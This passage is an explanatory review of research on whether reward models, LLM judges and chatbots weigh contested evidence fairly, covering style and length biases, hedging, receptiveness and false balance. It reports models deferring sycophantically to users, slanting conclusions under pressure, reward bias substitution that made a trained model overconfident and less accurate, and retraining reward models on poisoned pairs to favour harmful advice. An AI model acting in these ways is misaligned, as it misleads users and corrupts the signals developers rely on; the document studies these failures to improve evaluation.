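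Longer answers may also have been rated differently for legitimate reasons. The median answer had only 57 words, and an output limit cut off about 13% of answers mid-sentence, so extra words probably often added information. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, the effect of length fell to 1.84 points and the effect of viewpoint phrases nearly disappeared. These are associations in ratings of 2023 models, and Chen and colleagues did not vary length or phrasing experimentally.

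### When style and values conflict

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested cases where a user's values and style preferences favour different answers. They combined 18 sets of moral and cultural values, drawn from the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences to create 288 imaginary users. They gave six reward models and LLM judges a user's profile and two answers. One answer fitted the user's values but was in a style the user disliked, and the other had the right style but fitted the values less well. They did not tell the models whether values or style should matter more.

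All six favoured style, by an average of 33 percentage points, and the largest gap was 47 points. Because each profile contained about 200 statements about values and only four about style, the relevant value might have been hard to find. Ghate and colleagues repeated the test with four statements of each kind, including at least one relevant value, and still found a significant preference for style.

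Fairness does not require a chatbot to flatter its user's values, so a judge that ignored them would not necessarily be unfair. But the experiment does show that the best models could recognise which position an answer took, since they reached over 99% accuracy when the profile contained only the relevant preferences, and that they still followed style when they were not told what to prioritise. Written instructions that rank substance above tone may therefore help a judge. Ghate and colleagues found that accuracy improved when the instructions gave the correct priority.

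Reward models also lean towards some positions regardless of style. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on popular datasets meant to teach truthfulness and found that these models tended to lean left. Existing open reward models, which had learned from ordinary human preferences, also leaned left, and the larger ones did so more strongly. Ghate and colleagues later tested six newer systems without giving them a user profile. All six favoured secular answers over traditional ones on questions such as the importance of God, and most also favoured long, formal and difficult prose.

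A secular lean differs from a left-wing one, and neither result alone shows that a reward model weighs evidence unfairly. Either lean could come from the evidence on particular issues, the choice of statements in the training data, or a lower standard of proof for one side. Still, the finding by Fulay and colleagues means developers cannot assume that training a reward model for truth will also make it politically balanced.

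### Evidence that reward models learn content

Reward models can also respond to substance. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested two recent reward models on 799 requests for everyday advice about matters such as health, money and law. Each request had one sound answer and one harmful answer, both written in an equally competent tone. The sound and harmful answers had nearly the same average length, though the harmful ones contained somewhat more hedges. Both reward models scored the sound answer higher in every pair. One of them was the leaderboard model that penalised hedged answers in the tests by Fein and colleagues, so a reward model can have a clear style bias and still recognise good advice.

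Puri and Prakash then retrained the reward models on 1,000 pairs in which the harmful answer won. They wanted to study how bad data corrupts a reward model, but the experiment also tests whether reward models can learn content when the answers differ little in style. The winning and losing answers were close in length and in number of hedges. After retraining, the models favoured the harmful answer in 88% to 98% of the test pairs, most of which came from subjects absent from the retraining. Since the models could not have learned this from length or hedging, they must have picked up something about the advice itself, or some subtler feature that the researchers did not measure.

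A control experiment trained reward models to prefer the more polite answer in 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers. One of the models still scored sound advice above harmful advice in about 90% of the test pairs, but the average lead for sound advice fell from 37 points to 3. A smaller lead is easier for a style bonus to overturn, although the model's whole range of scores also shrank, so any such bonus may have shrunk too.

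The polite answers were also longer and contained 37% more hedges. After retraining, the model's scores depended more on hedges than before, so the control taught the model more than politeness.

Harmful advice is also easier to detect than unfair weighing of evidence. Puri and Prakash designed their harmful advice so that an ordinary reader would recognise it as bad. But an answer can hold one side's studies to a stricter standard than the other's without giving bad advice or saying anything false.

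Style can also be a valid guide to quality. A list may make an answer easier to check, and a hedge may accurately reflect a study's small size. A developer who removes all reward for such features would lose useful information along with the bias.

### Removing a bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and retrained the models with these new pairs added to the training data. The models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. When the researchers applied the method to length, jargon and vagueness together, the models' rate of choosing the vague answer fell from about 61% to 38.5%.

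Fein and colleagues instead corrected reward models from the inside, without retraining. Before it produces a score, a reward model represents a text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers, subtracted the average over direct answers, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, p, is a direction that stands for hedging. They then removed each text's component along it:

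h(corrected) = h − (p · h) p

The remaining numbers go into the score as usual. This works if the bias lies mostly along one direction and that direction contains little other useful information.

| Bias | Retraining: change in disagreement with people | Removing a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points | Not tested |
| Jargon | −17.1 points | Not tested |
| Length | −3.4 points | Reduced the bias |
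| Structure | +4.7 points | Not tested |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points | Reduced helpful agreement along with harmful agreement |
| Stated uncertainty | Not tested | Reduced the bias |
| Position of the answer | Not tested | Reduced the bias in three of five models |
| Model-specific style | Not tested | Classed as too complex for this method |

Only the changes in vagueness and jargon after retraining were clearly larger than chance. The increases for structure and sycophancy probably reflect the design of the new pairs. The added feature appears only in losing answers, so training lowers the weight the reward model gives it, even if that weight was no higher than the weight people give it.

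Neither method fixed sycophancy, the bias in the table most closely tied to treating different people fairly. A reward model should give credit for agreeing with a user who is right, but Fein and colleagues found that the signal for doing so was too entangled with the signal for agreeing with a user who is wrong. They say fairness is also likely to be hard to correct along a single direction, though they did not test it.

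### Bias substitution

Even when developers successfully suppress one bias, the chatbot still trains to maximise the remaining reward, which can push it towards another feature that the reward model also overvalues. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

They demonstrated it with a small, 3-billion-parameter language model and the same leaderboard reward model. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens (word fragments) and compared runs with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong one.

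| Outcome after training | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. But on open-ended questions the model became more confident and less accurate, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. A developer who checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this and judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

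Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score the resulting text as confident. The experiment does not fully separate this effect from the simpler effect of brevity, since a model with fewer words has less room both to qualify an answer and to work it out. Under either explanation, the penalty was meant to reduce padding but damaged something more important.

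Standard tests of reward models cannot detect this. RewardBench and *RM-Bench* score a reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but training leads the chatbot to write new answers that may not resemble them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this gap is fundamental by constructing four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and identical results on the fixed collection. Only the starting language model differs. After training, the correction works without side effects in the first case, improves the answers but shifts a second bias in the second, and trades one bias for another in the third. In the fourth, it removes useful information and makes the answers worse. No test on the fixed collection could tell these cases apart, even if it used the true quality of every answer.

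They also reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out substitution. With five of the corrections, true quality fell in at least one setting. One of these was the method of Fein and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, but that method still improved results with four of the five reward models.

They propose using the corrected reward model to select answers or train a model, then measuring the quality of the answers and any change in other features. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with at least two different starting models. For fairness, the list would need to be longer. For example, a developer who penalised empty both-sides phrasing would also have to check whether the chatbot had become vaguer, more deferential to the user or more confident than the evidence allows. Such a check can rule out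 substitution only among the features it measures.

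## Calm tone and hedging as signs of fairness

A reader can recognise a calm tone or a hedge without knowing anything about the subject, so both are easy to reward. Both are reasonable signs of fairness. A writer who has taken the opposing evidence seriously is less likely to sneer at the people who cite it, and one who has weighed mixed studies will usually have doubts to report. But a writer can also add a calm tone or a hedge after reaching a conclusion, however they reached it.

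### Conversational receptiveness

In 2020 Yeomans and colleagues described conversational receptiveness, the use of language that communicates a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. They found that speakers seem receptive when they hedge their own claims, stress points of agreement, acknowledge the other person's perspective and phrase things positively. A landlord could acknowledge, agree and hedge without conceding anything about a rent cap by telling a tenant, "I see why you want a rent cap, and we agree that rents are too high, but I think a cap might leave fewer flats to rent."

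*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links receptiveness to less conflict, greater persuasiveness and more even-handed evaluation of competing arguments. Receptive wording may therefore be some evidence that a person has weighed the arguments fairly. It is weaker evidence about a language model if its developers have rewarded the wording directly.

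One set of experiments separated how an answer is phrased from the verdict it gives. The experiments used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, limited to posts whose top-ranked comment said yes. A language model rewrote these comments to be more receptive and kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases. The rewritten comments still scored much higher on common measures of "social sycophancy", which treat validation, positivity and indirectness as signs of deference. Training a chatbot against those measures would penalise courteous disagreement along with flattery.

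The researchers then asked 200 people to compare original replies with receptive versions. On a seven-point scale, people rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher. The gap was slightly larger, 1.66 points, among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy for the poster does not explain the result. Receptive versions of language models' replies scored only 0.13 points higher, probably because the originals were already receptive.

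Since the verdicts matched, these figures roughly show how much wording can raise approval without any change in judgment, although the rewrites may also have been more fluent. Added courtesy can raise approval a lot for a blunt writer but only a little for a chatbot that is already courteous.

To measure actual deference, Isley and colleagues gave a model each conflict twice, once as the user told it and once as a neutral account in the third person. A pair of answers scores 1 if the model blames the user less in the user's own version, 0 if it blames the user more, and ½ if the verdicts match. The average score is therefore

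½ + ½ × (share of cases with less blame − share of cases with more blame)

This is a partial test of invariance, because the facts stay the same and only the perspective changes. A score of ½ means the model does not lean towards the user on average.

| Model | No special instruction | Told to be receptive | Judgment first, then a receptive rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
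| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

An instruction about manner alone also changed the verdicts. Without it, Claude's verdicts were harsher on the user more often than they were more lenient, by 6 percentage points, but with it they were more lenient more often, by 12 points. In the last condition, the model wrote its answer first and then used a tool to revise the wording while staying faithful to the judgment. Receptiveness still rose, by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini, but deference hardly changed.

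So a model can be receptive without deferring, at least when it reaches its judgment before adjusting the tone. But the rewriting step would preserve an unfair judgment as faithfully as a fair one. The deference score is also an average, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out, and the study covers only moral advice.

### Tone and conclusions under pressure

If a model's tone reflected how it weighed evidence, the two should change together. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, tested this by asking a language model to interpret summaries of invented study results. The results were of four kinds: a real effect, an apparent effect with another explanation (a confound), a well-supported finding of no effect, and a finding of no effect from a sample too small to settle the matter.

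They paired each summary with each of four instructions. The first asked for a neutral description and the second for complete honesty. The third told the model to be brutally critical and look only for weaknesses, and the fourth told it to search persistently for signs of significance. None asked for a false statement. They ran each combination 30 times, collecting 480 answers. An LLM judge, given the correct interpretation, then recorded whether each answer's conclusion was wrong and whether its tone was more positive or negative than the data warranted.

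| Data | Brutally critical: wrong conclusion | Brutally critical: shifted tone | Seeking significance: wrong conclusion | Seeking significance: shifted tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 97% | 100% | 3% | 47% |
| Confounded effect | 0% | 83% | 0% | 13% |
| Well-supported null | 7% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Null from a small sample | 70% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Under the neutral and honest instructions, no figure exceeded 13%. Across all 480 answers, the tone shifted in about 41% and the conclusion in about 18%. The contrast is clearest in the middle two rows, where the model nearly always reached the right conclusion but often used a slanted tone. The other rows are harder to interpret because the judge often applied the tone label to answers with a wrong conclusion, although Balani and Panda intended it for answers with a correct one.

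The errors did not always favor the result the user had asked for. When the model looked for significance in the small sample, it usually declined to claim an effect and mentioned the sample size. But it then called the result a clean or credible null, which the data could not support either. A grader looking for flattery would have missed this mistake.

A user who asks for brutal criticism is also asking for a harsh tone, so some of the change in tone came from the model following the request. The experiment used one model and one LLM judge, and it did not test whether training for a calm tone would change the conclusions. But it gives examples of tone and conclusions changing independently, which limits how much a grader can infer from tone.

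### Tone that varies with the user

A model's calm, encouraging tone may also change when a different person asks the same question. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, gave GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B 30 requests for career advice. They repeated each request with eight descriptions of the user, varying age, gender and whether the user was born in the United States or an immigrant. They fixed the format and approximate length of the answers, then counted words that expressed caution, courtesy and emotion.

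Neither GPT-4 nor Llama refused any request. GPT-4 hedged nearly twice as often for younger men, whether born in the United States (p = 0.012) or immigrants (p = 0.033), as for older women born in the United States. Llama's wording was less positive for older immigrant women than for younger immigrant men (p = 0.047). An older woman and a younger man could each find the tone of their own answer fair, because the difference is visible only when the answers are compared.

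These differences may be due to chance. The researchers compared all 28 pairs of the eight identities on four measures for two models, which makes 224 comparisons. If identity had no effect, about 11 would still be expected to fall below p = 0.05. They did not correct for this and call the study exploratory. They also did not measure whether the advice itself differed, so the audit is better evidence for the value of comparing answers than for any specific bias.

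*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises work by Jackson and colleagues, who found that language models were less likely to explain probabilities when users chose anxious words. So a gentle answer can leave out the information about uncertainty that a worried user needs.

### Three uses of hedging

A hedge can serve fair reasoning or undermine it, depending on how a model uses it across many claims:

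- A calibrated hedge tracks uncertainty. If "probably" stands for 80% confidence, about 80% of the claims that carry it should be true.
- A blanket hedge appears on everything, so the model says "may" about settled findings and guesses alike.
- A selective hedge appears on claims that help one side but not on equally supported claims that help the other.

Blanket hedging satisfies invariance but fails responsiveness. It resembles the vague answers that reward models overvalued in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Selective hedging fails invariance and is much harder to detect.

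Suppose that two users each ask a chatbot to summarise a study of rent caps. Both studies compared the same number of cities over five years with the same methods, but they found opposite results. The chatbot writes:

- For the first study: "Rent caps reduced the supply of rental housing by 6% in the cities that adopted them."
- For the second study: "The results suggest that rent caps may have increased the supply of rental housing by 6%, although other differences between the cities could explain this."

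The chatbot raised an objection only against the study that helps supporters of rent caps, although the objection applies equally to both studies. Neither answer looks partial on its own, because the first is clear and the second is careful. If readers take the first answer's wording to mean 90% confidence and the second's to mean 60%, the log-odds are about 2.2 and 0.4, so the study that helps landlords carries more than five times the weight of the other.

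Raters cannot see this pattern in ordinary preference data, because each pair contains two answers to the same prompt and so leaves out the summary of the other study. A rater could catch selective hedging in a single answer that discusses both studies, but only by noticing that an objection raised against one study also applies to the other.

### Whether hedges track uncertainty

Language models' hedges often track uncertainty poorly. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected people's ratings of how confident various phrases sound and used them to train a small program that gives a hedged sentence a confidence score. The researchers then checked whether models sounded more confident when their answers were right.

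On one set of factual questions, a randomly chosen correct answer from GPT-5 mini sounded more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one about 57% of the time, where 50% is chance. Instructing the model to hedge when uncertain raised this to about 67%. Fine-tuning a smaller model on examples of hedged language also made its hedges more reliable, so poor calibration is at least partly due to training.

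Perhaps models use each hedge consistently, but for a different level of confidence than people do. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the question again several times and counting how many new answers contradicted the sentence. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence over the sentences that contained it.

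These averages predicted GPT-5's confidence in new sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a typical error of 0.11 on the same kind of task and 0.26 on a different task. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of this agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader may therefore learn little about a model's confidence from whether it writes "possibly" or "probably".

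The problem arises partly because people also hedge out of politeness. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small language model from scratch on Classical Chinese texts, with no later training on human preferences. It expressed uncertainty at a rate of 8.3% on familiar questions but only 3.5% on unfamiliar ones. In the historical texts, officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed and confident answer. The researchers think the model learned this formula as part of answering familiar kinds of question.

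The difference had a p-value of 0.023, but it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run, which are not independent. Chen and colleagues call it "suggestive rather than definitive". Seven older English and Japanese models showed no significant difference. The Classical Chinese model did, however, assign lower probabilities to descriptions of invented historical events than to descriptions of real ones, so its probabilities reflected some information about what was familiar that its hedges did not convey.

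More hedging can also accompany worse reasoning. Under the neutral instruction in Balani and Panda's experiment, the model appropriately hedged more about the small sample, using an average of 6.8 hedge words, compared with 3.8 to 4.6 about the other data. But the highest average, 9.6, came from the brutally critical reports on a real effect, 97% of which wrongly cast doubt on it. A developer who scored reports by counting hedge words would have rated these highest. When instructed to be honest, the model used only 1.2 to 3.1 hedge words and made few errors.

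### How LLM judges score hedges

Language models used as judges may penalize hedging even when developers want more of it. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. GPT-4o, which was given a reference answer, accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were worded plainly and 73.7% when they were hedged. Human judges' accuracy barely changed, at 87.0% with hedges and 87.3% without.

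In another test, an LLM judge preferred a stronger model's answers to those of a weaker model 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedging to the stronger model's answers, the figure fell to 22.8%. Most of the judges preferred plain answers to both hedged answers and answers that expressed certainty.

Later judges vary widely in how much hedging and assertiveness affect their verdicts. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote pairs of answers so that the better one was hedged and the worse one assertive, then measured the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. The share was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.4% for Prometheus, a smaller model fine-tuned to act as a judge. For seven reward models, it was between 6.3% and 28.1%.

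Newer models do even better. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three judges choose between a correct but hedged answer and a wrong but assertive one. A separate test used answers whose positive emotional framing could distract the judges from whether they were correct. The researchers then added a warning about the relevant bias to the judges' instructions and repeated both tests.

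| Judge | Accuracy with hedged correct answers | With a warning | Accuracy with emotional framing | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 86.4% | 90.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 86.2% | 86.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 78.9% | 81.2% |

The two tests used different questions, so harder questions may partly explain the lower accuracy with emotional framing. But *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) also reports that emotional tone sways current LLM judges, while their old preference for answers in a particular position has almost disappeared. The effect of tone depended on the prompt, with some rewrites changing nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none.

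Most of these results concern questions with a known answer, where a hedge such as "I'm not sure" expresses the writer's doubt. A capable judge can ignore that hedge if it can identify the answer as correct. On a contested question, a hedge such as "the studies disagree" describes the evidence, so a judge has to assess that evidence to tell whether the hedge is warranted. A judge that is accurate on factual questions may therefore still fail to distinguish calibrated from selective hedging about rent control. Yin and colleagues also say their findings still need testing on more subjective tasks.

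### Reasons to reward tone and hedging anyway

Courtesy is useful even when it isn't evidence of fair reasoning, because people may stop reading an answer that insults them, however well reasoned it is. Participants in the study by Isley and colleagues thought the person asking for advice would be more likely to listen to the receptive rewrites. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 was a definite preference for the rewrite, the average was 1.0 for human comments and 0.24 for model replies. The researchers add that warmth and tact can be inappropriate when they obscure an important conclusion or reinforce a false belief.

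The argument for rewarding calibrated hedges is stronger, because they are part of an honest answer. A model that is 80% confident after weighing the evidence misreports its conclusion if it leaves out the doubt. Hedges can also help readers. Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made the 404 participants less likely to agree with an AI system and improved their accuracy. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

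Reward models may already contain some of the information needed to reward hedging properly. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, all of which penalised hedging. After the researchers removed the internal direction that represented hedging, each model scored direct answers higher on questions where it could identify the correct answer, and hedged answers higher on questions where it could not.

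Developers can also reward hedges that match how likely a claim is to be true, instead of rewarding any hedge. If they convert the model's wording into a probability p, they can subtract a penalty of (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. This penalty is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, and it penalizes both overclaiming and blanket hedging more than calibrated wording. For example, if 80% of a group of claims are true, the average penalty is 0.16 if the model expresses 80% confidence in each claim, 0.20 if it expresses certainty, and 0.25 if it expresses 50% confidence.

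Developers can check whether a chatbot's hedges are accurate only for claims whose truth they can establish, which excludes many contested claims. They would also need to check each side separately. Suppose a chatbot uses "probably" to mean 80% likely, and says it about 100 claims that help landlords and 100 that help tenants. If 70 of the first group and 90 of the second are true, the chatbot looks perfectly calibrated overall, even though it has overstated the landlords' case and understated the tenants'.

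## Presenting both sides as a sign of fairness

A both-sides layout gives two opposing positions similar space. It is the most natural marker to reward, because a grader only has to look for two paragraphs or two lists. Readers also like it. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the two camps approved almost equally of answers with a short paragraph for each side. Developers track something similar. Anthropic, for example, reports how well its models offer opposing perspectives.

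A two-sided layout is better evidence of fairness than a calm tone, because the answer must at least contain an opposing argument. But the layout can create false balance on a settled question, and on an open question the answer may list arguments without weighing them.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on 100 contested questions, 30 of which the evidence has settled. A judge gives one point to every answer that presents both sides. A chatbot that always presents both sides earns 100 points, while one that does so only on the 70 open questions earns 70. The reward therefore favours the chatbot that ignores the evidence. On the open questions, both chatbots get full marks whether or not they weigh the evidence.

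### False balance in the press

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) made the best-known measurement of false balance in *Balance as bias*, a study of how the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They took every sixth news story, excluding editorials and letters, for a sample of 636 out of 3,543 articles.

In this sample, 340 articles dealt with whether humans contribute to warming. Boykoff and Boykoff classified 52.65% of them as balanced, meaning they gave roughly equal attention to the human contribution and to the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain the warming. Another 35.29% presented both views but stressed the human contribution, the approach closest to the scientific consensus. The rest presented only the human contribution (5.88%) or stressed doubts about it (6.18%).

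In 1988 and 1989, most coverage stressed the human contribution. Balanced articles became the norm in 1990, when the United Nations' climate panel published its first assessment. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to politics and to a small group of newly prominent sceptics. This was a failure of responsiveness, because the coverage moved away from the scientific consensus without any change in the evidence to justify it.

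Tuchman and other researchers describe balance in news reporting as a substitute for checking claims. Like a journalist, a grader who compares chatbot answers on dozens of subjects may lack the time and expertise to check them. Interest groups can exploit a rule that rewards presenting two sides by supplying the second one. In 1998, the press obtained a draft plan by industry opponents of climate action, who proposed to measure their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

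Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 articles about what to do, and found that 78.20% gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. They counted this as bias too, because scientists broadly agreed that mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that coverage of the science had a false-balance problem but objects that their paper conflates what the science says with what ought to be done. This is a good objection, because research can estimate the damage from delay, but whether to impose mandatory limits also depends on how people weigh that damage against the costs of preventing it. The 52.65% figure is therefore better evidence of false balance than the 78.20% figure.

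Newspapers have since largely stopped treating the cause of warming as an open question. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, examined coverage from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers from five countries. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 90% represented the science accurately and about 6% (150) gave a false balance. The 2021 study included letters and editorials and covered different newspapers, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the 2004 paper. McAllister and colleagues also point out that researchers still often cite the 2004 paper as evidence of a current problem.

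### Whether chatbots retreat into false balance

A common fear is that chatbots, to please their users, will repeat the newspapers' mistake and tell a person who doubts climate science that the matter is open. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this on three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) with questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Cheon kept each question the same but varied the user's expressed attitude, which was neutral, concerned, mildly doubtful or strongly doubtful. Cheon then measured how often the 135,000 answers from the main experiment contained phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged or presented a false balance.

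None of the models resorted to false balance. When the user strongly doubted climate science, Llama used phrases asserting the scientific consensus nearly three times as often, while its use of hedging and false-balance phrases barely changed. Qwen also asserted the consensus more often, though in a softer tone, and Mistral's answers did not change. An LLM judge found almost no false balance in the answers at any level of doubt, which also counts against the simpler worry that chatbots treat every question as open.

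When the user was sceptical, Llama corrected myths about climate change more firmly, but its corrections of vaccine myths became slightly weaker. In a smaller experiment where the user grew more doubtful about climate change over five rounds, Llama stated the basic facts less firmly by the end, although it rejected myths more firmly.

Cheon then trained simple classifiers to detect the user's doubt from the models' internal activity, to check whether the models had registered it. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral, where chance is 50%. Mistral may have kept its answers because it barely registered the doubt, and it did start to change them under repeated pressure.

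A user's doubt is not evidence about the climate, so invariance requires the model's conclusion to stay the same. Llama's extra assertiveness could itself depart from invariance, although spending more words on the consensus is also reasonable when the user disputes it. Cheon's findings are evidence against the worry that these three models give false balance on these subjects. They may not hold for larger models, or for questions where the evidence is strong but less well known.

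### Listing without weighing

Presenting both sides of an open question can be appropriate and still involve no reasoning. A chatbot might say of rent control: "Supporters argue that caps protect tenants from sudden increases. Opponents argue that caps reduce the supply of housing." Like a blanket hedge, this answer is not responsive. To weigh the evidence, the chatbot would have to say how large the effect on supply seems to be and how good the studies are.

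A both-sides answer can also be biased in its choice of arguments. A chatbot could give landlords and tenants a paragraph each, but pair the strongest argument for landlords with a weak one for tenants. Even without this bias, a chatbot may draw on a narrow range of arguments. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by language models with essays by people in 195 *New York Times* debates. It found that 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments appeared only once in their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In one debate, all five models made much the same hedged case, which conceded a basic point and recommended moderation.

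Editors may have chosen the human contributors because they disagreed, which would explain part of the gap. But a person who consulted several chatbots could still see the same few arguments each time and take the repetition as a sign of agreement about what matters. Equal space does not solve this problem. Boykoff and Boykoff note that a new idea takes longer to explain than a familiar one.

Graders can ask for more than a two-sided layout. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes an evaluation, built with experts, in which an answer that appeals to "nuance" must contain content complex enough to justify the word. Otherwise, the appeal is treated as possible cover for a one-sided answer. A grader has to know the subject to apply this rule well, which makes the marker much harder to check.

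### Counting the sides

As Schorr reported in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (2026), *The Washington Post* tested six chatbots in June 2026 by asking them political questions designed by researchers and requesting 30-word answers. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. One of the six, Arya, comes from the right-wing platform Gab, which advertises its "conservative principles", according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

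| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both | Left-only minus right-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT model | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 points |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% | 63 points |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% | 47 points |
| Anthropic's Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 points |
| SpaceX's Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 points |
| Google's Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 points |

The last two columns measure different kinds of balance. Gemini usually balanced each answer, while Grok usually took a side but chose left and right about equally often over the whole set. A developer who rewarded both-sides answers would prefer Claude to Grok, but rewarding a small overall lean would lead to the reverse. A user who asks a single question sees whether that answer is balanced but not how the model leans overall.

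The count is good evidence that some models lean in one direction. The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions. If there were 30, the ChatGPT model gave only left-leaning arguments in 24 answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. If each of those 25 answers had been equally likely to lean either way, the probability of a split at least this far to the left would be less than one in a million.

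However, the count doesn't show why the answers lean one way. The lean could come from the evidence on these questions or from a higher standard for right-leaning arguments. A high share of both-sides answers is also hard to interpret, because a 30-word answer has only about 15 words for each side, which leaves little room to describe the evidence.

A study with longer answers produced different results for OpenAI's model. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models writing tasks in Swedish shortly before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 kinds of task, such as essays, speeches and press releases. They wrote neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions of each prompt and collected 148,302 responses. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each response on a five-step scale from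 wholly in favour to wholly against, with a separate label for refusals.

With neutral prompts, most of the OpenAI model's responses were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with 43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 for Claude and 9 for Grok. So OpenAI's model wrote balanced text most often in this study, but gave both sides least often in the *Post*'s test. A 30-word limit may push a model to pick a side that it would qualify in an essay, though the two tests also differed in language, questions and some model versions.

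The neutral category included merely descriptive or unclear text, so a neutral classification does not show that a response weighed both sides. Bruinsma and colleagues also have not finished checking the classifications against human judgments.

The results also show how much the wording of a request can matter. When the prompt was neutral, no model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. This may be partly because the neutral prompts were not entirely neutral. The paper's example asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites support. On a scale from −2 to 2, the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 in favour of introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 in favour of repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Conservatives in Sweden generally oppose the first and support the second, so these models seem to have argued for whatever the prompt proposed. Grok opposed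 the first and strongly supported the second.

Bruinsma and colleagues then compared the models' average positions with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but after correction for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. This is weak evidence of even-handedness, because an average near the middle can come from balanced texts or from one-sided texts that cancel each other out.

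### Perceived slant

Researchers can ask readers whether an answer seems slanted instead of counting the sides it presents. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this in 2025 with answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. They showed 10,007 Americans pairs of anonymous answers and collected 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

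*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw it in seven companies' models. People rated Google's models the least slanted and perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's. Republican hostility to the models cannot fully explain the perceived slant, since Democrats saw it too.

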